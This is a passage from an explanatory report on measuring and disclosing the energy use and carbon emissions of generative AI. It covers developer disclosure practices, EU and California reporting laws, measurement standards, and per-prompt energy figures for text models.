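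The Green Software Foundation's *SCI for AI Specification Ratified* describes a standard with two scores. The provider's score covers development and training, and the consumer's covers inference and monitoring, so that each party counts the emissions it can influence. This also prevents companies that use the same model from each reporting all of its training emissions. However, the foundation's project page, *Measure AI's Carbon Footprint with Purpose*, says that impacts in the early stages "often dwarf inference costs". Where that is true, as it can be for a model with few users, the consumer's score leaves out most of the total.

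AFNOR's specification covers the whole system, so the assessor counts every training run, including failed ones, and for a complete service adds the networks and users' devices. If the service relies on somebody else's model, the assessor counts a share of that model's impact in proportion to its estimated lifetime requests. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) follows the specification but stops before inference and leaves out failed runs.

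The choice between the marginal and average views hardly matters for an artist who makes one image with a popular model. If the model produces 10 billion images, each takes 2.9 watt-hours by the marginal view and 3.25 by the average view. If it produces only 10 million, the figures are 2.9 and 353. The higher figure fairly describes the electricity it took to make such an image possible, but it is a bad guide to what the artist should do next, because every further image lowers the average. The artist could almost halve it by helping to double the model's use, even though total electricity use would rise.

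If a studio with a yearly contract accounts for 1% of the model's lifetime use, its average share of the training is 35 MWh. Its marginal share is harder to treat as zero than the artist's, because the provider knows about the income in advance and can plan its next model around it. If the studio also orders a version trained on its own footage, that extra training happens only because of the contract, so all of it counts as the studio's under both views.

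The studio's account should therefore include the electricity for generation and any custom training, with its share of the original training on a separate line, as *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* recommends. Readers who take the marginal view can subtract that line. If the provider replaces the model mid-year, the line has to cover a share of the training of both models. To calculate its share, the studio needs the provider's forecast of lifetime use, which it can ask for before signing a contract, but an artist with a monthly subscription has no such leverage.

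## What developers disclose and what they leave out

A studio that wants to calculate its share of a model's training has to start from the developer's total, and for most models in use nobody outside the company knows it. Luccioni and colleagues checked what developers had published about 754 models released between 2010 and early 2025. The sample came from Epoch AI's database of notable models, meaning ones that were state of the art, highly cited or historically important. They sorted the models into three classes:

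- Direct disclosure: the developer stated energy use or emissions, either measured or estimated.
- Indirect disclosure: the developer published the training compute or released the model's parameters, so outsiders could make an estimate.
- No disclosure: the developer did neither.

Between 2010 and 2018, no developer in the sample gave energy or emissions figures, and only 17% of the models came with enough information for outsiders to estimate them. Models were small then, and few people asked for these figures. Disclosure improved from 2019, and the share of each year's models with published energy or emissions figures peaked at 10% in 2022. That share then fell sharply, and by the first quarter of 2025 most new notable models again had no disclosure. Luccioni and colleagues tentatively link the reversal to the commercial race after ChatGPT, whose developer published very little about the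 model's training or size.

The classes define disclosure generously. A direct disclosure can be as rough as GPU-hours multiplied by rated power and a national average carbon intensity. Releasing a model's parameters counts as indirect disclosure because anyone can then run the model and measure the electricity it uses, but this gives almost no information about training. If the classes covered only training, some of these models would move to the class with no disclosure.

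People also tend to use the models with the least disclosure. OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many companies' models, publishes how many tokens each model processes. Of its 20 most used models in May 2025, only Meta's Llama 3.3 70B had direct disclosure, while two from DeepSeek and one from Mistral had indirect disclosure. Models with no disclosure processed 84% of the tokens, those with indirect disclosure 14%, and Llama 2%. These shares exclude the companies' own apps, such as ChatGPT, and open models that people run on their own machines. The apps have far more users, so 84% is probably too low for language models as a whole.

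### Open models and the Transparency Index

Hugging Face added a field for training emissions to its model pages in 2022. In *Hugging Carbon* (2026), Wang, Ming and colleagues found that 2,422 of the site's more than two million repositories use it. Fewer than 200 give further energy or emissions details in their descriptions, so under 0.2% disclose any footprint. That percentage somewhat understates how often developers disclose, because many repositories are re-uploads or compressed copies with no new training to report.

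Wang and colleagues then looked at models with more than 5,000 downloads. They report 5,227 of them, although their breakdown adds up to 6,638. In the breakdown, 742 repositories (11%) give enough information, such as the hardware and GPU-hours, to check an estimate in more than one way. Little or nothing usable is available for 70% of the language models, compared with 10% of the models for images or several media. The latter group also includes models that only recognise or label pictures, so the 10% figure doesn't show that image generators are unusually open.

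For each popular model, Wang and colleagues estimated the training emissions from whatever the developer had published and filled the gaps with typical values. They tested the method on 292 models with disclosed emissions. About 74% of the estimates were within a factor of two of the disclosed value, and 82% were within a factor of three. Before calculating these shares, they discarded disclosures that looked unreliable and removed the largest and smallest 5% of the errors. Restoring the removed errors would lower the 74% only to about 72%, but restoring the discarded disclosures could have a larger effect. Many of the disclosed values are also estimates themselves, which developers calculated from GPU-hours and rated power.

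The tested models include some of the few generators of pictures and video with a disclosed footprint:

| Model | Disclosed emissions | Estimate by Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1 (images) | 11.25 t | 13 t |
| Stable Diffusion 2 (images) | 15 t | 17 t |
| Stable Video Diffusion (video) | 19 t | 13 t |
| Llama 3 70B (text) | 1,900 t | 1,010 t |
| Llama 3.1 405B (text) | 8,930 t | 8,176 t |

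Estimates accurate to within a factor of two can distinguish training emissions of 15 tonnes from 1,000 tonnes, but they are not accurate enough to rank the three Stable Diffusion models. The estimated emissions for the video model are about the same as for the first image model, while the developer's figure for the video model is well above its figure for the first image model.

Developers of closed models disclose very little of the information this method needs. For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) invited 13 companies with open or closed models to report on 100 indicators, then scored them. The indicators include the energy, carbon emissions and water of the final training run, the hardware, and the computing used with and without experiments. The average score across all topics fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. New indicators and companies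 scored for the first time, such as DeepSeek and xAI, may explain part of the drop.

AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer of language models, became less open about energy between 2024 and 2025. In 2024 it reported that training had used 570 to 760 MWh and caused 2 to 300 tonnes of carbon emissions. In 2025 it reported neither figure. The 2024 figures were also of limited use. The energy range is narrow, so nearly all of the 150-fold spread in emissions must come from the carbon intensity of the electricity, which means the company either didn't know or didn't say what kind of electricity it had used.

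IBM scored 95 overall. Midjourney, the only company in the group known mainly for making images, scored 14, tied with xAI for the lowest score. But the overall score is a poor guide to environmental disclosure. Mistral was also among the lowest scorers, though it had just published one of the fullest environmental assessments of any commercial model.

### What fills the gap

The best-known energy figure for ChatGPT, about 3 watt-hours per request, didn't come from its developer, OpenAI. Luccioni and colleagues traced it to a 2023 Reuters interview in which John Hennessy, the chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet, said that an exchange with a large language model probably cost ten times as much as a keyword search. Later that year, the researcher Alex de Vries combined this remark with the 0.3 watt-hours per search that Google had given in a 2009 blog post.

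Each step behind the 3 watt-hour estimate is weak. Hennessy had no connection with OpenAI, and search engines had changed greatly since 2009. Reuters called AI a "billion-dollar search problem" in its headline, so Hennessy may well have been talking about money rather than electricity. Yet of 100 news articles on ChatGPT's energy use, 53 gave the 3 watt-hour figure or the comparison with a search, and only five included a call for caution or more transparency.

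In June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a blog post that the average query uses about 0.34 watt-hours, nearly nine times less than the earlier figure. Both numbers could be right for their time, since models and chips had changed in two years. But Altman didn't say what an average query was, which model answered it or how the figure was measured. Hugging Face's *What kind of environmental impacts are AI companies disclosing?* (2025) gives the statement a D for transparency, and calculates that 2.5 billion such queries a day would use about 310 GWh a year. That total covers only use, and OpenAI has published no figure for training.

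Public calculators give estimates that differ by a factor of up to 58 for the same model. They need the model's size, the hardware and the number of requests each chip handles at once, and their makers have to assume these when developers don't publish them. Carbon Trust asked all the leading developers for data and got no substantive reply.

### What the published figures include

Developers that do publish figures count different things:

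| Developer | Example | Includes | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Llama 3.1 405B: 8,930 t | Electricity of the training chips, at rated power | Rest of the server, experiments, manufacture, use |
| Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) | Olmo 3 series: 4,251 t | Chips and other equipment, experiments, manufacture | Use by the public |
| Mistral | Large 2: 20,400 t | Training, 18 months of use, manufacture | Electricity in kWh |
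| Salesforce | Selected business models | Electricity and emissions of training and use | Manufacture |
| OpenAI | 0.34 Wh per average query | Unknown | Training, emissions, method |

Mistral reported more than twice the emissions that Meta did for its largest model, although Mistral's model has less than a third as many parameters. Mistral may have included far more in its total, run its chips on dirtier electricity or trained less efficiently, and the published figures aren't enough to tell which. An outsider can at least refine Meta's figures by replacing the 700 watts per chip with a better number, as in the Scout example, but can't do the same for Large 2 because Mistral disclosed neither electricity use nor GPU-hours.

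In other respects, Mistral's assessment is the most complete from a company that sells its models. The consultancy Carbone 4 and the French environment agency ADEME worked on it, and outside experts reviewed it. It covers emissions, water use (281,000 cubic metres) and the depletion of metals and minerals. Mistral also reported emissions of 1.14 grams of CO2e for a 400-token answer from its chatbot, Le Chat.

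Mistral's figure of 20,400 tonnes of emissions combines training and use, but according to Hugging Face, Mistral has said elsewhere that training caused 95% of the model's lifetime emissions. That leaves about 1,000 tonnes for everything else. If all of it came from 400-token answers, at the 1.14 grams Mistral publishes for each, the model wrote around 900 million of them in 18 months. Dividing the full 20,400 tonnes by that number gives an average of about 23 grams per answer, 20 times the published figure, which covers only the marginal emissions of one more answer.

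Ai2's accounts are the most useful for checking other people's estimates, but Ai2 is a non-profit, so its openness is little evidence of what a company would agree to disclose.

The software company Salesforce is more like the companies that stay silent, even though it has announced plans to report energy and emissions. In *Measuring AI's Environmental Impact*, it said that its model cards, the fact sheets it publishes with its models, would give estimates for pretraining, later training and use. Salesforce bases the estimates on the type of hardware, how busy it was, how long it ran and the data centre's region. The first models covered include First Name Match and Account Match. Judging by their names, these are small tools for sorting customer records, so their figures are no guide to a large generative model.

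The companies that own most of the data centres publish annual reports, but Eric Masanet, who studies data centres at the University of California, Santa Barbara, told Marketplace's *How much is AI contributing to climate change?* (2026) that most or all of the industry's reports don't list AI separately. Google's reports, for example, show its total emissions rising, but not how much of the increase came from training Gemini and how much from YouTube.

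The companies' reports also differ in how much they disclose. Alex de Vries-Gao, the researcher behind the 3 watt-hour estimate, ranked four companies on transparency for Axios' *AI boom puts Big Tech's transparency to the test* (2026). Meta came first, Google and Microsoft roughly tied for second, and Amazon came last, partly because it doesn't disclose its electricity use. Only Meta reports the water that power stations use to supply its electricity, which de Vries-Gao calculated was about 24 times the water used at its own data centres. Microsoft had recently begun to publish water and power figures for individual sites. These could help with training estimates, but only if Microsoft also said which models it trained at each site.

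### OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI

Three of the best-known developers publish less than the big data centre owners. Raimonde and Maxwell reported in *AI giants are quiet on climate in sign of post-ESG Wall Street* (Bloomberg, August 2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed no greenhouse gas emissions, set no net-zero targets and published no sustainability reports. The public also does not know the emissions from the models of SpaceXAI, the part of Elon Musk's SpaceX that now includes xAI.

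OpenAI told Bloomberg it had a sustainability steering committee and was working with its data centre partners ahead of a new California reporting deadline. Anthropic said it was measuring its company-wide footprint with Watershed, a carbon accounting firm. Both companies were hiring people for the work. SpaceX didn't respond.

Stock-market filings have added little information. Before selling shares to the public, a US company must file an S-1, which describes its business and risks. SpaceX revised its S-1 to name water scarcity as a risk but didn't address emissions. According to Joshi (2026), in *BRIEFING*, Anthropic's filing describes exposure to gas prices and competition for gas supplies, and presents renewable power as too expensive. Joshi, a strong critic of the industry, adds that Anthropic has never disclosed any energy or emissions data.

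Outsiders therefore estimate emissions from what the companies buy. In November 2026 Anthropic agreed to buy gas-fired generators with a capacity of 1.7 gigawatts, and Joshi puts their emissions at about 6 million tonnes a year. That is roughly 400 grams per kilowatt-hour if the generators run at full power all year. The rate is reasonable for gas, but the generators will probably run for fewer hours. The estimate also doesn't show how much of the power would go to training.

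Marketplace reported the week after California's November 2026 deadline that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had published a carbon report. The required reports may not show much, because they cover the fuel a company burns and the electricity it buys, and both developers rent much of their computing from other firms. Raimonde and Maxwell point out that the two could classify emissions from rented computing as supply-chain emissions, which a court has for now excluded from the requirement. Anthropic would find it harder to leave out fuel burned in generators it ran itself.

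### The reasons for silence

Developers usually justify publishing so little by saying that there is no agreed method, that comparisons would be unfair, that the press would sensationalise the numbers, and that the numbers are trade secrets.

The lack of an agreed method is a real problem, and it explains why the published numbers don't match, but it doesn't explain why so many companies publish none. Maura Hodge, who leads sustainability work at the accounting firm KPMG in the US, told Bloomberg that there is no standardised way yet to measure emissions from training and hardware. Kara Hurst, Amazon's chief sustainability officer, told Axios that the company would love to see a single standard. But most of the disagreement is about how to assign emissions to models and outputs, and a developer can publish the chip type, GPU-hours, metered electricity and location without settling it. Meta,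 Ai2 and Mistral have each published some information without a standard, and Amazon could report its total electricity use from its bills.

The worry about unfair comparison is also justified, because a developer that counts more looks worse. Mistral's total, unlike Meta's, includes manufacturing and use. Google gives a related reason for not publishing a company-wide figure for water efficiency, saying that a global average would hide how it adapts to local conditions. That is a good reason to publish local figures, as Microsoft has begun to do, but a weak reason to withhold the average. De Vries-Gao estimates from Google's data that Google would rank last of the four on water efficiency.

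Publishing only selected numbers can also make comparisons unfair. Amazon reports the best water-efficiency figure of the four companies but discloses the least overall. Hugging Face similarly objects to per-query figures, such as OpenAI's and Google's, when the company doesn't also give the total. Efficiency can improve while total emissions rise. According to Hugging Face, this is why British regulators banned easyJet advertisements that promoted low emissions per passenger-kilometre.

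The fear of sensational use has some basis in past cases, but those cases mostly support disclosure. The "five cars" and 3 watt-hour figures both came from outsiders who lacked the developer's data. Luccioni and colleagues write that inflated estimates give developers a bad name, which makes them even less willing to publish. Disclosure would benefit a company whose true figure was lower than the public estimate, while silence would benefit one whose figure was higher. Outsiders cannot tell which of these a silent company is.

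Trade secrecy is the most convincing of the four reasons, at least for a new model. Many AI companies guard environmental information "like a trade secret", according to Marketplace's *California tries to track AI's environmental impact* (2026). Boris Gamazaychikov, who carried out the count of 754 models while at Salesforce and has since co-founded the advisory firm Sustainable AI Group, told Axios that competition makes companies reluctant to share. The formulas for estimating electricity from a model's size also work in reverse. A competitor that knew how many megawatt-hours a run had used, and on which chips, could estimate the training compute to within about a factor of two, and then roughly guess the model's size and cost. Meta and Ai2 lose little by publishing these figures because they release the models anyway.

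Competition is a much less convincing reason to withhold figures for older models and company totals. OpenAI gave Patterson and colleagues measurements for GPT-3 within about a year of its release. It has also disclosed its total computing capacity, so an annual electricity total would reveal little more to competitors. A company can also publish emissions without revealing the details of training, as Mistral did by leaving out electricity use. Luccioni and colleagues add that food companies list their ingredients despite fierce competition.

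A simpler explanation is that few people with power over these companies have demanded the numbers. Todd Cort, who teaches sustainability at Yale, asked Bloomberg what incentive a company has to discuss a risk when neither the law nor shareholders require it. Funds with environmental or social themes took in about $485 billion in 2021 and lost $82 billion in 2025. The timing alone proves little, because competition between developers grew over the same years. But a lack of pressure would explain the missing company totals, which trade secrecy doesn't. It also fits the fact that OpenAI and Anthropic both began hiring people to do the accounting once a legal deadline approached.

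Wan and colleagues found that companies selling mainly to other businesses were considerably more open than those selling to consumers. Business customers have their own emissions reports to complete, and Gamazaychikov expects pressure from them to achieve more than regulation in the near future. An image or music service that sells monthly subscriptions to individuals would be the last to come under that pressure.

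## What laws and measurement standards require

The European Union is the only jurisdiction that makes AI developers record how much energy a model used. Regulators can ask for the record but must keep it confidential, so the public can't see it. Most other reporting laws require figures for a whole data centre or company, and the standards that define a figure for a single output are voluntary.

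### The EU AI Act

Article 53 of the AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model to write technical documentation and keep it up to date. Annex XI lists the contents, which include the computing and time used for training and the "known or estimated energy consumption of the model" (*AI Act Documents*). A developer that doesn't know the energy consumption may estimate it from the computing used.

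The annex leaves room for very different estimates. The three for Llama 4 Scout range from 2,030 to 6,200 MWh; all start from computing resources, and the annex doesn't favour any of them. The Act lets the Commission prescribe a method. According to Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement*, the Commission has ordered a study and consulted on a measurement framework, which could also lead to an energy and emissions label for AI.

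Not every creative model falls under Article 53. White & Case's *Energy efficiency requirements under the EU AI Act* explains that a general-purpose model must be able to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently. Under a rough test in the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a model qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP (about a third of what GPT-3 needed) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Music isn't on that list, so a model that makes only music may need no documentation. Free and open-source models are also exempt unless they are large enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

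The documentation goes to the Commission's AI Office and national regulators when they ask for it. Companies that build a model into their own products receive a shorter set of information, listed in Annex XII. This set includes the model's architecture and number of parameters, but no energy figure.

Under the Act's timetable, these duties began in August 2025, and in August 2026 the Commission gained the power to fine developers for breaking them. Developers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office doesn't have to publish its requests for documentation, so outsiders can't tell whether any developer has handed over an energy figure, or how good it was.

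### Whether the Act covers inference

The energy figure that Annex XI requires seems to cover only training. Both this figure and the computing figure belong to a list about the model's elements and the process of developing it, and people use a model after its development. The fallback of estimating energy from computing also points towards training, because training is the only computing that the list mentions. One can still argue that the energy figure should include inference, because the annex requires the computing used "to train the model" but the energy consumption "of the model".

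The narrower reading probably fits the text better, although it leaves out most of the energy a popular model uses. Ebert, Gamazaychikov and colleagues (2026) also doubt that the annex supports a duty to report inference energy, even though their legal survey, *The Global Landscape of Environmental AI Regulation*, argues for stricter rules.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission (2025) published to help developers comply, goes further than the annex because developers that sign its transparency chapter also document the amount of computing used in inference. Most major developers have signed the Code, though Meta refused and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Signing is voluntary, and a signatory that thinks the Code goes beyond the law can leave and demonstrate compliance in another way.

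Even with the Code, regulators would receive a count of operations, which is a poor guide to electricity use. Morrison and colleagues found in tests that roughly the same computing used 12 times as much electricity when prompts arrived one per second as when they arrived together.

### Rules for buildings rather than models

Ebert and colleagues compared the EU, nine countries and the international framework, which they count as eleven jurisdictions. Reporting duties become much rarer as they get closer to an individual model:

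| Duty | Where it exists |
|---|---|
| Emissions reporting for certain industries | All ten, but the US doesn't enforce its federal rules |
| Mandatory reporting specific to data centres or the wider IT sector | EU and Japan |
| Disclosure for individual AI models | EU |

The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive applies to data centres of 500 kW or more, roughly the power that 500 H100s draw with their servers. Operators report to a central database, but the public can see only aggregate numbers. Japan requires large energy users to report their consumption and plans for improvement, and wants data centres to reach a PUE of 1.4 by 2030. China sets efficiency standards but doesn't require public reports. In Brazil, new tax incentives for data centres depend on renewable electricity and better reporting, and a pending bill would require annual energy figures.

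These rules can improve data centre buildings, but they can't show how much energy a model uses. Two data centres can report the same consumption and PUE while one answers billions of simple searches and the other a much smaller number of difficult questions. In the benchmark that Ebert and colleagues cite, models that reason at length before answering used 30 times as much energy on average as models that don't.

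California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, applies to individual AI systems. It requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, including its sources and volume, but doesn't require them to report the energy or computing used. The summaries could still help with an estimate if they included the precise volume, since the FLOP method needs the number of training tokens.

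### Company reports in California and Europe

California's corporate emissions law, SB 253, covers companies formed under US law that do business in the state and have total annual revenue above $1 billion, according to *Corporate Disclosure of Climate Data* from the law's regulator, the California Air Resources Board. About 2,500 companies qualify, including the largest AI developers. Most firms that sell only image or music generation are probably below the revenue threshold. A developer formed abroad is not covered unless it has a US company that qualifies on its own.

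The first reports, due on 10 November 2026, cover Scope 1 (emissions from fuel a company burns) and Scope 2 (emissions from the electricity it buys). Hours before the deadline, a federal appeals court allowed these reports to go ahead but blocked the Scope 3 reports on supply chains, due in 2027, and a companion law on climate-related financial risks (Mirza, 2026, *What's next for California's climate laws following an appeals court split decision*). California can still appeal to the Supreme Court, according to Marketplace.

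Some companies can comply this year without giving any figures. According to Farella Braun + Martel's *CARB Provides Updated Guidance on California Climate-Reporting Laws*, a company that was neither collecting emissions data nor planning to in December 2024 may send a letter saying so. CARB has also said it will use discretion in enforcing the 2026 reports. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had published figures by the week after the deadline. Even full reports would give one total for each company, with no breakdown by model, and could leave out rented data centres.

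The EU's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive is broader because it includes Scope 3, which captures emissions from rented data centres that would otherwise go unreported. Raimonde and Maxwell expect it to apply to OpenAI and Anthropic by 2029. The EU narrowed the directive in December 2025, and it now covers non-European groups only if their EU turnover exceeds €450 million. Neither company has reported figures under it so far, and Raimonde and Maxwell warn of further delays. These reports would also cover whole companies.

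### The UN initiative

On 23 June 2026, António Guterres launched the UN's AI Environmental Transparency Initiative, calling on AI companies to disclose their carbon, water and land footprints and to run all data centres on renewable energy by 2030. The initiative aims to make the figures comparable across companies, according to UN University's *UN Secretary-General launches AI Environmental Transparency Initiative* (2026). Kaveh Madani, who led the UN University study behind the proposal, called it "a gift" to the industry because real figures could correct exaggerated claims about AI.

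The initiative is voluntary, and the UN didn't present it to the industry beforehand (Schonhardt 2026, *UN chief urges AI industry to quit fossil fuels*). Companies have mostly answered with general support. Axios found in July that executives at the largest technology companies tend to say they favour transparency, but their reports differ widely. Amazon's Kara Hurst said shortly before the launch that every company building data centres should disclose its footprint, but Amazon still doesn't publish its electricity use. Mistral comes closest to what Guterres asked for, having published carbon and water figures a year before the initiative began.

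The UN climate talks in November brought a further "clean AI pledge". LAist's *Study estimates magnitude of US data center pollution* (2026) reported both the pledge and an estimate that the 400 largest US data centres emit more greenhouse gas in a year than Denmark. That estimate again covers whole data centres and doesn't separate AI from other computing.

### What the measurement standards count

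A law that requires an energy figure needs a definition of what to measure. The available standards use different measurement boundaries and units, so two correct figures for the same model can differ greatly.

AFNOR Spec 2314, the French specification for frugal AI, has the widest measurement boundary because it covers a whole service for a year. That suits a broadcaster deciding whether to run an AI service at all. But the result depends on how many people use the service, so it can't be compared directly with another company's result.

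The Green Software Foundation's Software Carbon Intensity for AI produces a rate instead of a total. It builds on the foundation's general formula for software:

score = (electricity × carbon intensity + share of hardware manufacture) ÷ number of units

On the average American grid, the electricity for the 90-watt-hour video clip causes 37 grams of CO2e emissions. Manufacturing the chip adds about 0.6 grams, based on Nvidia's figure for an H100 and a three-year life, so the score is roughly 37.5 grams per clip. The formula uses the local grid's carbon intensity, so buying certificates doesn't lower the score. It also excludes training, which the standard puts in a separate score for the provider.

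The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, publishes guidance for assessing AI systems (ITU-T L.1801). It takes a life cycle approach, but assessors can choose different units and boundaries, so the results are informative about a single system but a weak basis for comparing several. In 2025, ISO, the international standards body, published a technical report on measuring and reporting the impacts of AI and data centres (ISO/IEC TR 20226). As a technical report, it offers methods but imposes no requirements.

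Product category rules, which are still only proposals for AI, would settle more of these choices. Industries such as concrete already use them to fix the unit, boundary and allocation method for one type of product, so that buyers can compare suppliers. For AI video, the rules could adopt Carbon Trust's proposed five-second clip at fixed settings. Text, images, music and video would each need separate rules, which would have to be updated whenever a new kind of model made the old settings meaningless.

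### Should disclosure for each model be mandatory?

The main argument for requiring public disclosure is that buyers can't choose a more efficient model if they only see figures for buildings and companies. Voluntary reporting hasn't supplied the missing figures, and it lets each developer choose the measurement that makes it look best. Ebert and colleagues want developers to publish each system's yearly energy use, carbon emissions and water use, the number of requests, the spread of energy use per request, and the regions where the computing takes place. They also want vetted researchers to have a right to check the data.

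The number of requests and the spread matter because a single average can mislead. Suppose 99% of a service's requests are text prompts that use 0.34 watt-hours each and 1% are video clips that use 90 watt-hours each. The average is 1.24 watt-hours, which is nearly four times what a prompt uses and about 1/73 of what a clip uses. A useful law would need to require separate figures for each type of output, which Ebert and colleagues don't state explicitly.

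The cost of reporting is a fairly weak objection for large developers, who already track their GPU-hours and pay for the electricity directly or through rent. It is a much stronger objection for people who fine-tune models at home, but a threshold like the Commission's 10²³ FLOP would exempt nearly all of them.

The objection that disclosure would expose trade secrets is harder to dismiss. Ebert and colleagues reply that competitors couldn't work out a company's setup from its inference energy, because that depends on too many things, including the model's design, the software and the number of requests handled together. This is convincing for a yearly total but less so for training energy, which competitors could use to estimate roughly how much computing a run took. The number of requests is also commercially valuable information. Publishing training figures a year or two late would remove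 much of the risk.

Labels also risk false precision. If the law accepts estimates based on different assumptions, a label could rank models by their developers' choice of method rather than their energy use. This is a good reason to publish the method and inputs with each result, and to delay star ratings until there is a common test. The AI Energy Score, a project that runs models on identical hardware and awards one to five stars, is one such test, but that hardware may be quite different from what a company uses in its own data centre.

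Whether developers can avoid reporting requirements by moving abroad, as some critics expect, depends on whom each law covers. California's law applies according to where a company was formed, so it doesn't cover many foreign developers. The AI Act applies to anyone who puts a model on the EU market, even if it was trained elsewhere. Enforcing the Act against a small foreign firm may still be difficult, and a firm could choose not to offer its model there.

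### A usable number for a musician or a studio

To state the footprint of one song, a musician needs the electricity use or emissions per song, and preferably a share of the training footprint. No law in force requires a provider to supply either. The energy figures required by the AI Act go only to regulators, and a musician cannot divide a company-wide total reported under California or EU law among songs without knowing everything else the company did.

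A studio that builds a model into its own product can ask for the information in Annex XII. It could use the number of parameters to roughly estimate the operations needed for each text token, but it would still have to guess what hardware was used and how heavily. A studio that only buys finished clips through a website probably doesn't qualify for this information, because it isn't integrating the model into its own system.

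The Green Software Foundation's consumer score is the standard that comes closest to what both need. A music service could publish it as grams per minute of audio, and a musician could multiply that by the minutes generated, including rejected versions. The EU's possible label would be less helpful if it showed only a grade, because a musician couldn't add up grades to calculate an album's footprint.

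## Text and images

Among the products of generative AI, text and still images have the best measurements of energy use. Google has measured its own chatbot, and two open benchmarks run other models on known hardware. A page of text typically takes less than half a watt-hour and an image takes one or two, but hidden reasoning, long inputs and discarded drafts can multiply either figure by ten or more.

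### Why some texts use more energy than others

The energy a model uses to write an answer is roughly the number of tokens multiplied by the energy per token. The best open measurements of both come from ML.ENERGY, a benchmark that runs models with the kind of software commercial services use. Version 3.0, announced in February (The ML.ENERGY Newsletter, *Release*, 2026), added reasoning models and Nvidia's newer B200 chips.

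In *Where Do the Joules Go?*, Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the energy use of 46 models. In ordinary conversation, answers averaged 717 tokens and used 0.05 watt-hours of chip energy. On graduate-level science questions, with reasoning switched on, they averaged 6,988 tokens and used 1.3 watt-hours, 25 times as much. The extra length accounts for a factor of ten of that increase. The rest comes from higher energy per token, which depends on how many requests share a chip.

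A chip can fetch the model's parameters from memory once for a whole batch of requests, and larger batches can cut the energy per token by a factor of three to five. But the chip also has to store intermediate results for everything written so far in each conversation, so long answers leave room for fewer requests. With Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B, one B200 chip could handle 512 ordinary conversations at once but only 128 reasoning ones, and the reasoning conversations used twice as much energy per token.

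Part of the 25-fold difference arises because science questions are harder than small talk. But when AI Energy Score gave 40 open models the same 1,000 prompts, the average difference was still 30-fold. *The rise of AI reasoning models comes with a big energy tradeoff* (Metz and Bass, 2025) reports that a slimmed-down version of DeepSeek's R1 went from 0.05 watt-hours per prompt to 7.6 with reasoning turned on, and one of Microsoft's Phi 4 models went from 0.02 to 9.5. OpenAI's largest gpt-oss model used 5.3 watt-hours on its low reasoning setting and 8.5 on high. A commercial service would probably use less energy per prompt, because AI Energy Score runs one prompt at a time and leaves much of the chip idle.

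Many services hide the model's reasoning, so a writer who asks for a four-line poem may not know that the model wrote thousands of tokens first.

Long inputs also increase energy use. In *TokWatt*, Bahi (2026) collected 134 published estimates and adjusted them all to include servers, cooling and other building loads. A short chat answer takes 0.34 watt-hours, an answer about a 10,000-token document takes 2.9, and one about a 100,000-token document takes 40, though the last figure rests on a single estimate. At 250 words per answer, a model could write an 80,000-word novel with about 110 watt-hours. A single question about the finished manuscript could take another 40, unless the service had stored its earlier processing of the text. An agent that plans, drafts and revises on its own rereads its material many times. Bahi gives 150 watt-hours for one task delegated to a coding agent, based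 on one analyst's usage logs, but there is no comparable figure for fiction or journalism.

### Google's median prompt

Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, metered the machines that serve Google's Gemini chatbot. They recorded power at the machines' power supplies, included the machines that Google keeps in reserve, added cooling and other building loads, and divided the total by the number of prompts. The median text prompt in May 2025 used 0.24 watt-hours:

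| Part of the system | Energy per prompt |
|---|---|
| AI chips while working | 0.14 Wh |
| Ordinary processors and memory | 0.06 Wh |
| Idle machines in reserve | 0.02 Wh |
| Cooling, power conversion and other overhead | 0.02 Wh |

Counting only the active AI chips, and only in the most efficient tenth of data centres, gives 0.10 watt-hours for the same service. Many benchmarks use a similar method, so they can make a model look much more efficient than a complete figure would. Google's count excludes training, the internet connection and the user's device.

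"Median" has an unusual meaning here. Elsworth and colleagues calculated the average energy per prompt for each model behind the chatbot, ranked the models by that average, and took the one that served the middle prompt. The 0.24 watt-hours is therefore one model's average. Google does not name the model or report the typical length of its answers.

Google prefers the median because a small number of very demanding prompts would distort an average. The median is reasonable for describing a typical prompt, but multiplying it by the number of prompts does not give the total energy used. If 90% of prompts used 0.24 watt-hours and 10% used the 4.7 watt-hours that Bahi gives for a reasoning answer, the median would be 0.24 but the average would be 0.69.

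The carbon figure, 0.03 grams of CO2e per prompt, needs more caution because it uses a market-based rate of 94 grams per kilowatt-hour. At Google's location-based average of 345 grams, the figure would be about 0.09 grams, including chip manufacture.

Google also reports that the median prompt's energy fell 33-fold in a year, which implies about 8 watt-hours in May 2024. It attributes a factor of 23 to better models and 1.4 to busier machines. Moving most users to a smaller model would also lower the median, so not every kind of answer necessarily became 33 times more efficient. After such a rapid drop, a figure from May 2025 may already be well out of date.

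OpenAI reports that an average query uses 0.34 watt-hours but doesn't explain the figure, which is plausible for a plain answer. Bahi found five estimates for large services such as ChatGPT and Gemini, all between 0.24 and 0.42 watt-hours. Three of them came from separate outside groups. The wider set of 33 estimates for short answers ranges from 0.03 to 3.3 watt-hours, mostly because it mixes small and large models and old and new methods.

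| Output | Energy | Method | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median Gemini prompt | 0.24 Wh | Elsworth and colleagues: metered in service | Servers, idle machines, building |
| Average ChatGPT query | 0.34 Wh | OpenAI: no method given | Unknown |
| Short chat answer | 0.34 Wh (0.16–0.99) | Bahi: median of 7 estimates | Servers, building |
| Reasoning answer | 4.7 Wh (1.1–34) | Bahi: median of 10, mostly from one model-based study | Servers, building |
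| Open models, conversation | 0.05 Wh | Chung and colleagues: measured | AI chips only |
| Open models, reasoning | 1.3 Wh | Chung and colleagues: measured | AI chips only |

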